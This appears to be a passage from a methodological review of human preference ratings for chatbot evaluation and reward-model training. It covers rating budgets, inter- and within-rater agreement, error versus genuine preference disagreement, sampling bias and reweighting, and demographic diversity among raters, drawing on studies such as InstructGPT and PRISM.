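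Most comparisons of chatbots report a win rate, which is an average of preferences. Homan and colleagues suggest adapting their method to such studies by dropping the gold responses and modelling the ratings that each system receives. When the metric is an average, there is much less reason to collect many ratings per item (a large $K$). *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that Dorner and Hardt reached a similar result for binary comparisons. Under particular assumptions, they found that a sufficiently large budget can favour new items over repeated labels.

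Rater assignment probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Homan and colleagues and *Forest vs Tree* both treat every rating as if it came from a new person. But assignment does affect how many ratings a study needs. Riley and colleagues compared random assignment with a rule that the same rater must judge every system's translation of a given document. The rule roughly doubled the stability of the English–German rankings, because a lenient rater could no longer favour whichever systems they were assigned. It requires no extra ratings. Side-by-side comparisons already follow this rule, since the rater sees both responses at once.

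Sharing the work equally between raters had less consistent effects. It made the English–German rankings more stable and the English–Chinese rankings less stable. The English–Chinese raters disagreed more about individual documents but agreed more about the overall ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between pairs of raters, compared with 0.69 for English–German. Any one of them who judged many documents would therefore arrive at much the same ranking. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce the noise. Equal shares make sense if the result is meant to apply to other raters, because when one person judges most of the items, the result mostly reflects that person's opinions.

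### When the same raters judge many items

The 2026 work on multi-level annotator modelling by Pandita and colleagues drops the assumption that each response comes from a new person. It bootstraps real answers, meaning it resamples them with replacement, instead of drawing responses from fitted distributions. Its three resampling schemes preserve different amounts of information about who gave each answer.

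- The first scheme draws a set of items and a set of raters, and uses every selected rater's answers to all the selected items. It requires data like DICES, where everyone judged everything.
- In the second scheme, the raters are drawn separately for each item from the people who judged it. A rater's habits therefore don't carry over from one item to the next.
- The third scheme suits crowdsourced data in which a small group judges a whole batch of items. It draws batches, then items within each batch, then raters from the group that judged that batch.

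If one rater calls nearly every conversation unsafe, a sample under the first scheme that happens to include this person three times will shift towards "unsafe" on every item. Under the second scheme, the person appears at random on different items, so the shifts mostly average out. The second scheme therefore understates how much results would change with a different group of raters.

On the toxicity data, replacing the second scheme with the third raises the budget needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500 ratings. The best $K$ remains 1, so the extra ratings go to more comments. With a smaller flaw in system B ($\epsilon=0.2$ instead of 0.3), the budget rises from 1,000 to 5,000. For mean absolute error at $\epsilon=0.3$, the budget rises from 500 to 1,000 and the best $K$ from 9 to 20. On DICES with the smaller flaw, 25,000 ratings were enough for a significant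 difference in accuracy under the second scheme, but 50,000 were not enough under the first.

The direction of these changes is more convincing than the exact numbers. DICES contains 43,050 answers, so a simulated study with 50,000 has to reuse some of them. The toxicity data have only about five ratings per comment, so drawing 20 responses for a comment mostly repeats the same few ratings. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five raters, its p-values behaved much like those for the toxicity data. The best $K$ for the toxicity data may therefore be low because so few people rated each comment.

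The best split also depends on the simulator. For accuracy on DICES, *Forest vs Tree* gives a budget of 1,000 ratings with one response per item. The second resampling scheme, which also ignores rater habits, gives 5,000 ratings with 40 responses per item. The budgets aren't directly comparable because the simulators generate answers and introduce errors differently, but someone planning a study would draw opposite conclusions about how many responses to collect per item.

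Neither $N$ nor $K$ says how many different people took part. If $J$ people share the work equally, and $U$ is the variance of their average preferences between the two systems, the variance of a plain average is roughly

$$\frac{V}{N}+\frac{U}{J}+\frac{W}{NK},$$

where $W$ now covers only what remains after allowing for differences between people. The middle term is the one that the design effect captures. The short-story experiment, with seven annotators and 60 pairs of stories, gave rough estimates of 0.28 for $V$, 0.38 for $U$ and 3.29 for $W$ on the scale of its statistical model. All four designs below use 420 ratings.

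| Story pairs | Responses per pair | Raters | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7 | 7 | 0.26 |
| 420 | 1 | 7 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 7 | 70 | 0.13 |
| 420 | 1 | 70 | 0.12 |

Increasing the number of story pairs from 60 to 420 barely changes the standard error, while increasing the number of raters from seven to 70 halves it. The number of raters therefore matters most here, and a researcher who considered only $N$ and $K$ would overlook it. It would matter much less for a task with a clear rule, where $U$ is close to zero.

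### What a study needs to record

Which of these calculations researchers can repeat on their own data depends on the records they kept. If they kept only the majority answer for each item, they can resample items but cannot measure the variation between responses. The second scheme requires all the individual answers. The first and third also require a persistent identifier for each rater, to show which answers came from the same person.

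Pandita and colleagues report that public benchmarks often omit rater identifiers. A random code is enough, so nobody needs to publish names. Each rater's code has to stay the same throughout the study, because a new one for every batch would make one person look like several. The database that Christiano and colleagues described would need at least this extra field.

Researchers should also record which batch each item belonged to, which raters could have been assigned that item, and which system output each rater saw. Without a record of the output, a change in the system's answer to the same prompt can look like a disagreement between raters.

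A small pilot study can supply the variances that the planning formula needs. If ten people all judge the same 20 items, the researcher can roughly estimate how much preferences vary between items and between people ($U$) before spending the rest of the budget. An estimate of $U$ from ten people is imprecise, but it is better than assuming $U$ is zero.

### Training a reward model

All of these budget studies are about evaluating finished systems. None trained a reward model, so their recommended values of $K$ should not be used to plan training data collection.

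Findings from other kinds of training data are mixed. Homan and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Lin, Mausam and Weld, which found new items with single labels more valuable than extra labels for old items. They also cite a 2008 study by Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, which examined when repeated noisy labels improve a model and assumed that every item has one correct answer. *Unveiling the Multi-Annotation Process* (2023) varies the number of annotations per example from 1 to 100 and argues that a model can perform at its best with fewer than the maximum. According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, the point at which extra annotations stop helping can depend on whether a model learns the distribution of answers or only ranks items by uncertainty.

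There is a good theoretical reason to start with one rating per item when training a pooled reward model. Spreading five ratings across five pairs of responses, instead of collecting all five on one pair, gives a less precise estimate of each reward difference but covers more kinds of behaviour. Because the model's parameters are shared across items, the noise in individual ratings partly averages out. New pairs are especially useful while an agent's behaviour is still changing.

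Some findings about evaluation data should also apply to training data. Answers from the same rater are correlated in both. Rater identifiers are at least as useful in training data, because a reward model cannot learn how raters differ unless the data records who gave each answer. And if each pair has only one response, there is no second answer to help determine whether a surprising one is a slip or a real preference.

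A direct test would be fairly simple. With a budget of 10,000 comparisons, researchers could train some reward models on 10,000 pairs judged once and others on 2,000 pairs judged five times, using the same raters and the same number of answers from each. They would need several training runs for each design, and held-out raters to judge the results.

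## Disagreement between raters as error or as difference in preference

When two raters answer the same question differently, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. Asking both of them again often settles which it is, but asking a third rater won't. Even when both repeat their original answers, the disagreement can have more than one cause.

### Measuring agreement and consistency

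Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of chatbot responses. Both choose response A on 45 pairs and both choose B on 25. They differ on the other 30, each choosing A on 15 of them. Their raw agreement is 70%.

Some of these matches would happen by luck. Each rater chose A 60% of the time, so two people answering at random with that habit would agree on $0.6^2+0.4^2$, or 52%, of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, a common chance-corrected measure, divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement:

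$$\kappa=\frac{0.70-0.52}{1-0.52}\approx 0.38.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha extends this correction for chance to rating scales, incomplete data and larger groups of raters.

Within-rater inconsistency is how often a rater answers the same question differently on another occasion. If the first rater judges 50 of the pairs again a week later and changes 10 answers, the inconsistency is 20%.

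The same data can look better or worse depending on how agreement is measured. In *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence in language models, three annotators chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39.18% of items, more than six times the 6.25% expected from random guessing. Exactly two agreed on another 52.54%, so two annotators picked at random would agree about 57% of the time, a little over twice the 25% expected by chance.

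Kappa can mislead in the other direction, by being low when annotators almost always agree. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use remembered preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. Raw agreement was 99.5%, but because their judgments barely varied, chance agreement was also 99.5%, which makes kappa 0.

Because repeating questions takes time, *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) looks for contradictions among answers a rater has already given. For example, a rater might prefer sentence 1 to sentence 2, sentence 2 to sentence 3, and sentence 3 to sentence 1. The test can miss unreliable raters, since coin-toss answers would produce such a cycle in only a quarter of triplets. A careful rater can also produce one by judging two pairs on grammar and the third on fluency.

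### Two populations with the same answers

Two hypothetical populations of raters compare response A with response B. In the first, everyone finds the choice difficult and picks A with probability 0.6. In the second, nobody finds it difficult, and 60% of people always pick A while 40% always pick B.

Suppose each person in one population chooses response A over response B 60% of the time, while in a second population 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B. If a researcher collects one answer from each of 1,000 people in either population, about 600 will choose A and 400 will choose B. The Bradley–Terry model fits the reward gap that reproduces the 60%, which is $\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41, in both cases. An agent trained on that reward will favour A, which everyone in the first population slightly prefers but 40% of people in the second would reject every time.

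| | Everyone picks A with probability 0.6 | 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of single answers for A | 60% | 60% |
| Fitted reward gap | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Two different raters agree | 52% | 52% |
| Chance-corrected agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Same rater gives the same answer twice | 52% | 100% |

Only the last row of the table differs between rater error and difference in preference. Recruiting more people only makes the 60% estimate more precise. Measuring agreement between raters doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because a kappa of 0 is compatible with a population in which everyone is completely certain.

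The comparison also works for cases between these extremes. Let $p_j$ be the probability that rater $j$ picks A, and suppose that repeated answers are independent. Asked twice, rater $j$ gives the same answer with probability $p_j^2+(1-p_j)^2$. Averaging this over raters and subtracting the probability that two different raters agree leaves

$$\text{within-rater agreement}-\text{inter-rater agreement}=2\operatorname{Var}(p_j).$$

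The difference is zero if all raters have the same $p_j$, and 0.48 in the second population. Five raters would usually be enough to tell the two extremes apart, because in the first population all five would repeat their answers only $0.52^5$, or 3.8%, of the time. Intermediate cases need many more raters. Researchers also have to keep raters from answering from memory, for example by waiting a few days and swapping the order of the responses.

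A study with one participant cannot show whether preferences differ between people. If the participant picks A over B ten times out of ten, they almost certainly aren't choosing A with probability 0.6, but those ten choices would be the same whether everyone else preferred A or 40% of them preferred B.

Real raters can resemble the second population. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators was modest, with an alpha of 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. But their own ratings were highly stable when they rated the same pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. They apparently had different ideas of what counts as similar.

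Preferences between chatbot responses can be much less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated their judgements after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so the study has no comparable figure for agreement between people, and the formula above can't be applied.

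### Agreement rates in language-model training

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts. They defined a good summary as one they would judge good themselves, so a labeler who disagreed with them was in error by definition. They wrote detailed instructions, answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, and kept only labelers who agreed with them often enough.

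On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the training data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. When researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, so much of the original disagreement probably came from oversight or a difference in criteria, though people also influence each other when they discuss an answer.

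A simple error model fits these numbers well. Suppose every pair has a right answer, which labelers find 83% of the time and researchers 84%. Labelers would then agree with each other 72% of the time and researchers 73%. The majority of three labelers would agree with a researcher 79% of the time, close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues report. But the calculation is the same if, for each pair, about 83% of people really prefer one summary and 17% the other. All of these figures compare different people, so they can't distinguish error from preference.

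*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used looser instructions. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose the more helpful and honest response or, in a separate task, the more harmful one. They mostly decided for themselves what these words meant. The researchers selected the crowdworkers for the quality of their writing rather than for agreement. On about 320 comparisons, researchers and crowdworkers agreed roughly 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. The looser instructions may explain part of the gap between this agreement rate and the summarisation study's, but the tasks and recruitment also differed.

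*Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety. Agreement was 62% when crowdworkers gave a single overall preference. Two people can agree about which response is more helpful and which is safer, yet disagree overall because one of them cares more about safety. Splitting the question makes the labels more consistent, but someone still has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

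Recent figures show no obvious trend. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs of responses.

| Study | Judgement | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Better of two summaries | 72% between labelers |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Preferred response | 73% between training labelers, 77% between held-out labelers |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | More helpful or more harmful response | 63% between researchers and crowdworkers |
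| *Safe RLHF*, 2023 | Overall preference | 62% between crowdworkers |
| *TaP*, 2025 | Better response, or a tie | Nearly 80% between annotators |
| *SocialArena*, 2026 | One of four labels | 57% between annotators (calculated) |

These agreement rates aren't directly comparable. An extra answer option gives people another way to disagree, while leaving out undecided answers, as Stiennon and colleagues did, raises agreement. Agreement also depends on the difficulty of the pairs. In the summarisation study, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

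### Agreement and the accuracy of a reward model

Researchers usually test a reward model by checking how often it predicts a person's choice. Disagreement between raters limits this accuracy, because a model without information about the rater can do no better than always predict the more popular answer.

The ceiling is not simply the agreement rate. With two options and an inter-rater agreement of $a$, the best possible accuracy lies between

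$$a\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

If two raters agree 72% of the time, the highest accuracy a model can reach in predicting a rater's choice is between 72% and 83%. The lower value applies if raters are unanimous on some items and evenly split on all the others, and the upper value applies if every item divides them in the same proportion. A model can exceed the agreement rate because it can always predict the most popular answer, whereas a second rater sometimes gives an unpopular one.

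When Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on summaries of news articles, it agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, while labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. The highest agreement with labelers that any model could have reached was between 66.9% and 79%, so the reward model's room for improvement was somewhere between 0.4 and about 12.5 percentage points.

The ceiling also depends on the kind of disagreement. Knowing who is answering could let a model be right every time in the second imaginary population, but wouldn't help in the first. A model with full information about the rater is limited only by within-rater inconsistency. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among people whose answers it had not trained on, and participants repeated 73.9% of strong preferences. The two figures are close, but the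 repeat rate comes from 46 comparisons by ten people, and its 95% interval runs from about 60% to 84% even if the comparisons are independent. Accuracy can also exceed the repeat rate, for the same reason it can exceed inter-rater agreement.

High agreement does not prove that the answers are valid, because raters can share a mistake. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. If nobody clicks the links, the raters will agree and the reward model will learn to favour invented links. Selecting raters who agree with the researchers can also raise the agreement rate.

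Language models agree with each other even more than people do, at over 90% in *TaP*, but similar models may make similar mistakes. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed whether chatbots' responses supported users' agency. The alpha between one person's score and the average of the others was 0.32, while OpenAI's o3 model reached 0.58 against the human average. o3 therefore predicted average opinion better than a typical crowdworker did, but this doesn't show that it judges agency better. The researchers tended to side with o3 when they inspected disagreements, so the case for its judgement depends partly on their own judgement.

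A reproducible average doesn't imply consensus either. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each. The two sets of estimates matched closely, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975 in the two conditions. The second imaginary population would also pass this test, because about 60% of each half would choose A.

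### Questions that people read differently

Asking raters the same question again separates random answers from stable ones, but stable differences may not be differences in preference. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguity and interpretation alongside differing values as sources of disagreement. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may read as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Both will repeat their answers and appear to have different preferences, even if they want the same things from a chatbot. In that case the researcher should clarify the question instead of modelling two kinds of people.

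Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested how much answers change when the goal stays the same. All participants learned the same scoring rules for a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and receives 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared short paths through the game.

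Even raters who share a goal can mean two different things by "better". One path may collect more points within the clip, while the other reflects wiser decisions that pay off after the clip ends. The standard reward model assumes that people judge by the points within the clip, called the partial return. They could instead judge by regret, which measures how far the decisions fall short of the best available ones. The researchers tried several ways to move people towards one reading or the other.

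| Change | Participants per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant number beside each path | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Train people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | 10 | Significant | None |
| Reword the question | 9 | Significant but small | Small, not significant |

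The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, but instead significantly shifted their answers towards regret.

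The significance tests compare individual answers rather than people, so the results from groups of nine or ten may suffer from pseudoreplication. The first experiment is stronger, with about 40 people per group, but it showed them numbers that couldn't be displayed in real use, where the reward function would be unknown. In most conditions, agents trained on the altered answers also reached near-optimal scores more often. As an exception, training people to use partial return in the original game led to poor reward learning, even though their answers followed the intended rule.

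These results are good evidence that an interface can change people's answers without changing their goals. If half the participants had read the original question as being about points and half as being about decisions, the two halves would have disagreed consistently despite having the same goal.

### Answers without a settled preference

Some raters may have no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study in which Converse found that people's answers to several political questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers. They argue that judgements about harm, tone or political neutrality often don't reflect an existing preference, because the rater either has no opinion (a non-attitude) or makes one up on the spot from whatever stands out (a constructed preference).

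People do not always use a scale from 0 to 100 consistently. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, the same annotator's ratings of near-identical exchanges differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 cases (20%). In PluriHarms, where annotators rated how harmful prompts were, the figure was 36% for prompts with similar meanings. One annotator rated two versions of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

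They then examined 44 PRISM cases in which the two exchanges were identical but the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. One annotator, for instance, had rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers chose these cases for their inconsistency, so the percentages do not apply to ratings in general. The classification also depends on their judgment of whether someone could hold an opinion about the content. An annotator who rates a greeting erratically may have no opinion about it, or may be moving the slider carelessly.

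Ghafouri and colleagues found that, in PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. They take this as a sign that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But part of the relationship may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. A filter could then remove people who do have a view of harm, but a milder one.

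These measurements suggest excluding or downweighting non-attitudes, improving the questions that produce constructed preferences, and applying methods for diverse preferences only to answers that pass consistency checks. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models. Some older evidence goes against simple versions of it. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out labelers with low agreement rates did not help their reward model, and that low-confidence answers were less useful than confident ones but still worth including. Ratings on a 100-point scale may also be less stable than comparisons, in which raters only choose the better of two concrete responses.

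### The rater's state during the work

A rater can also have a clear preference that depends on the circumstances. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write this into the Bradley–Terry model by giving each response a reward $r_s$ that depends on the rater's state $s$, such as rested or strained. If $w_s$ is the share of answers that people give in state $s$, the pooled data follow

$$\bar P[A\text{ preferred to }B]=\sum_s w_s\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_s(A)-r_s(B))}}.$$

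Suppose rested raters split evenly between a warm response and a more measured one, while strained raters choose the warm one 70% of the time. If 40% of answers come from strained raters, the warm response wins 58% of comparisons and gets a reward advantage of 0.32. Collecting more answers under the same conditions won't move the win rate back towards 50%.

Those numbers are invented, and the hypothesis is untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that most public evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from preference ranking. Preference datasets also rarely record breaks, workload or what a rater saw earlier in the day.

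Asking again on another day would reveal an effect of the rater's state only if that state had changed. If every session follows the same exhausting shift, raters may give exactly the same answers each time. A direct test would have the same people judge the same pairs both when rested and after demanding work, in random order, and compare the changes in their answers with the changes between two rested sessions.

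## Rater diversity and who the results apply to

Raters with clear and stable preferences can still give a misleading result if they differ from the people who will use the system. Adding raters reduces the error due to chance but not sampling bias, the error that comes from recruiting too many people of one kind.

Suppose that two groups compare the same two responses. In group X, 70% of people prefer response A, and in group Y, 40% do. The future users are half X and half Y, so 55% of them prefer A. But the researchers recruit through a website that is popular with group X, and 80% of their raters come from that group. Their expected result is

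$$0.8\times 70\%+0.2\times 40\%=64\%.$$

With 100 raters, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 73% and just reaches the true figure. With 1,000 raters it runs from 61% to 67%, and with 10,000 from 63% to 65%, so the researchers become more certain of a figure that is 9 points too high. A random sample of only 31 users would typically be off by about 9 points too, so it would be as accurate as this pool could be at any size.

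A pooled reward model trained on the skewed answers would give A an advantage of 0.58, but the correct advantage for the users is 0.20. The bias can also reverse the ranking. If only 25% of group Y preferred A, 61% of the pooled answers would still favour A, although most users would prefer B.

### Reweighting

If researchers know which group each rater belongs to, they can correct the average by weighting each answer by the group's share of the target population divided by its share of the pool. Here the weight is $0.5/0.8=0.625$ for group X and $0.5/0.2=2.5$ for group Y, and the weighted result is 55%. When training a reward model, researchers can multiply each comparison's penalty by the same weight.

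The correction makes the result less precise. A pool of 150 raters would contain only 30 from group Y, and a percentage based on 30 people has a margin of error of about 18 points. The researchers would know only that between about 22% and 58% of group Y prefers A, and that figure determines half of the weighted result. The margin of error for the whole weighted result is 9.7 points. Recruiting 75 people from each group would have reduced it to 7.6 points.

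Correcting for several characteristics at once is harder. Two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups make 30 combinations, so a sample of 150 raters has an average of only five in each.

Weights also correct only for what the researchers recorded. The members of group Y who sign up for paid online work may differ from the rest of the group, in which case the weights give extra influence to unusual people. If nobody from a group took part, there are no ratings to weight. The correction was not possible for many robot and game studies, because none of the 22 studies with outside raters in Muslimani and Taylor's survey described those raters well enough.

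### Held-out raters from the same source

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers through Upwork and Scale AI. They wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful responses, so they selected applicants partly on a screening test and partly on how often the applicants agreed with the researchers. Most of the labellers were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons labelled by only one person each.

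The held-out raters who later preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 came from the same vendors as the training labelers but had not taken the screening test. In a second check, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices and 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in their training set. The drop of about three points suggests that the models had learned a little about individual labelers but mostly preferences the labelers shared.

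The training labelers and held-out raters might still share preferences that are peculiar to the vendors' workforce. If 80% of that workforce belonged to group X, about 80% of each group of raters would too. Both groups would choose response A around 64% of the time, and the test would succeed even if users chose A 55% of the time. Held-out raters recruited through the same channel come from the same population, so their approval doesn't show that a system would please people the vendors never reach.

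To test whether a reward model works for a new population, a study has to leave a whole group of raters out of the training data. For example, Ouyang and colleagues could have trained a reward model on data from their American labelers and tested it on data from those in Southeast Asia.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the InstructGPT paper, acknowledges limits on whose preferences its results represent. The labelers followed instructions written by the researchers and judged prompts that came mostly from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, those customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. OpenAI also acknowledged, in a post about InstructGPT, that these influences don't guarantee alignment with the preferences of any broader group.

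### A larger and more varied pool

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Participants wrote their own opening prompts and scored responses from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each score is linked to the participant's persistent ID and detailed profile.

The pool includes a British and an American sample of at least 300 people each, matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. The match wasn't exact, and the researchers could only partly correct the remaining differences. For other countries they ran 33 separate studies, with quotas to prevent the countries with the most online workers from dominating. Everyone spoke English and came from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The pool still leans towards White, Western and educated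 people.

A sample that matches the census can still include too few people from a small group to measure that group's views precisely. In a representative sample of 300, a minority that makes up 10% of the population has about 30 members, so its results have the same 18-point margin of error as group Y's. To learn what a minority thinks, researchers have to recruit more of its members than its share of the population would provide, then weight the responses to estimate the overall average.

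Kirk and colleagues used these data in an experiment to test how the choice of raters affects everyone else. They repeatedly drew a small group of participants, found the language model that this group rated highest, and calculated how satisfied a whole population would be if it had to use that model. Some groups were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative sample. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over.

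Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the American data, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population than groups of 100 people drawn from the full sample. Groups of 100 white people, however, seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but their choices left non-white people worse off. A more uniform group probably settles on the majority's favourite more reliably. A researcher who looked only at the population average would have concluded that leaving out non-white people improved the choice.

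No model would have suited everyone, whichever raters were chosen. Even the most popular model for the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on the screen, compared with 25% if favourites were random.

The rankings of models depended on who took part, how many people took part, and what they talked about. With random samples of 100 people, the top ten models were hard to tell apart. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and a small version of Llama ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of this movement is probably chance, because the regional samples are smaller than the full one. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where participants were free to choose any topic, while the opposite was true of Claude 2.

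Raters who write their own prompts influence which topics are covered as well as how responses are rated. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and older people asked more about elections and travel. In statistical models relating personal characteristics to topics, 11% of the possible links were significant at a level where chance would produce about 1%. Changing the pool of raters can therefore change a model's ranking even if everyone would judge any given response alike. But topics don't account for all the disagreement, because Kirk and colleagues also found differences between people who asked essentially the same question.

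### Groups and individuals

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, measured how ratings differed between groups and then trained models on each group's ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, such as toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The responses were about gender and came from a model without safety training. The researchers sometimes told the model to answer from a particular perspective, such as that of a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy.

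Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. People aged 51 to 60 rated them about 41% less helpful than the youngest group did. These percentages appear to be changes in odds, which this kind of statistical model estimates. If so, when a woman has a 50% chance of rating a response above a given point on the toxicity scale, a comparable man has a 45% chance.

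These differences are small beside the variation between people in the same group. Agreement on toxicity within groups was low, with alpha ranging from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants. Ali and colleagues don't report what share of the variation the groups explain, but it can be roughly estimated from their percentages. If those percentages are changes in odds, the difference between men and women explains about 0.3% of the variation in toxicity ratings. The age difference in helpfulness, which is proportionally the largest, would explain about 2% even if the two age groups were equally large. Gender, age and politics are therefore poor predictors of how a person will rate a response.

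The demographic make-up of a pool can still matter when group membership explains little of the variation in single answers. In the example at the start of this section, a person's group explains only 9% of that variation, and knowing it would raise the accuracy of the best possible guess from 55% to 65%. Yet recruiting too many people from group X moved the overall result by 9 points, because a big pool largely averages out individual differences but doesn't correct a skew towards one group.

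The variation in ratings that demographics don't explain includes careless answers as well as personal taste. Data such as DICES, where every rater judged every conversation, can show which raters are consistently strict or lenient, even without repeated questions.

In the training experiments, Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven language models on ratings from different groups, keeping the number of ratings equal. They also varied technical choices, including the rating scale and how they handled disagreement among raters. The language model GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

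| Comparison | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Ratings from women instead of men | 0.035 lower |
| Five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no scale | 0.044 lower |
| All ratings kept instead of a majority vote | 0.084 lower |
| Direct preference optimization instead of GRPO | 0.139 lower |

(GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. For the last row, Ali and colleagues trained the models on toxicity and emotional awareness together.)

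In this study, technical choices affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Ali and colleagues conclude from the third row that disagreement contains useful information. Part of the benefit of keeping every rating could come from having more data, since it gives about three ratings per response and a vote gives at most one. However, averaging the ratings also gives one label per response, and it reduced toxicity nearly as much as keeping them all (0.229 against 0.242). That supports their conclusion, because an average, unlike a vote, preserves some of the minority's view. Training only on unanimous ratings had little effect (0.039), but raters disagreed on 85% of the responses, so this method had far less data.

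Models trained on ratings from liberals scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on ratings from conservatives, and models trained on ratings from white raters scored 0.046 higher than models trained on ratings from Black raters. In both cases, the group that had found the original responses less emotionally aware produced the higher-scoring model, possibly because stricter raters give training more to correct. But a single language model assigned the scores. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, which doesn't show that conservative or Black raters would score the finished models the same way. The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes the model. To find out which group's model is better for which people, researchers would have to ask each group to judge the models trained on the other group's ratings as well as its own.

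### Varied raters and similar responses

Diverse raters cannot express their different preferences if the responses they compare are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If both answers are secular, religious raters can only choose between them on other grounds, such as tone or length, and the reward model learns nothing about whether they wanted a religious answer.

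To see how common this problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, with four responses to each. One was a language model's default answer, and the researchers had edited the other three so that one was balanced and two represented opposite values. They focused on two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One contrasts secular and rational values with traditional ones, and the other contrasts self-expression with survival, meaning an emphasis on economic and physical security.

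In every country, participants' average choices clustered around the balanced response but spread widely in all directions. Some of that spread is probably noise, because each person's score on a dimension is based on only about seven choices. People who picked at random would also score around the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

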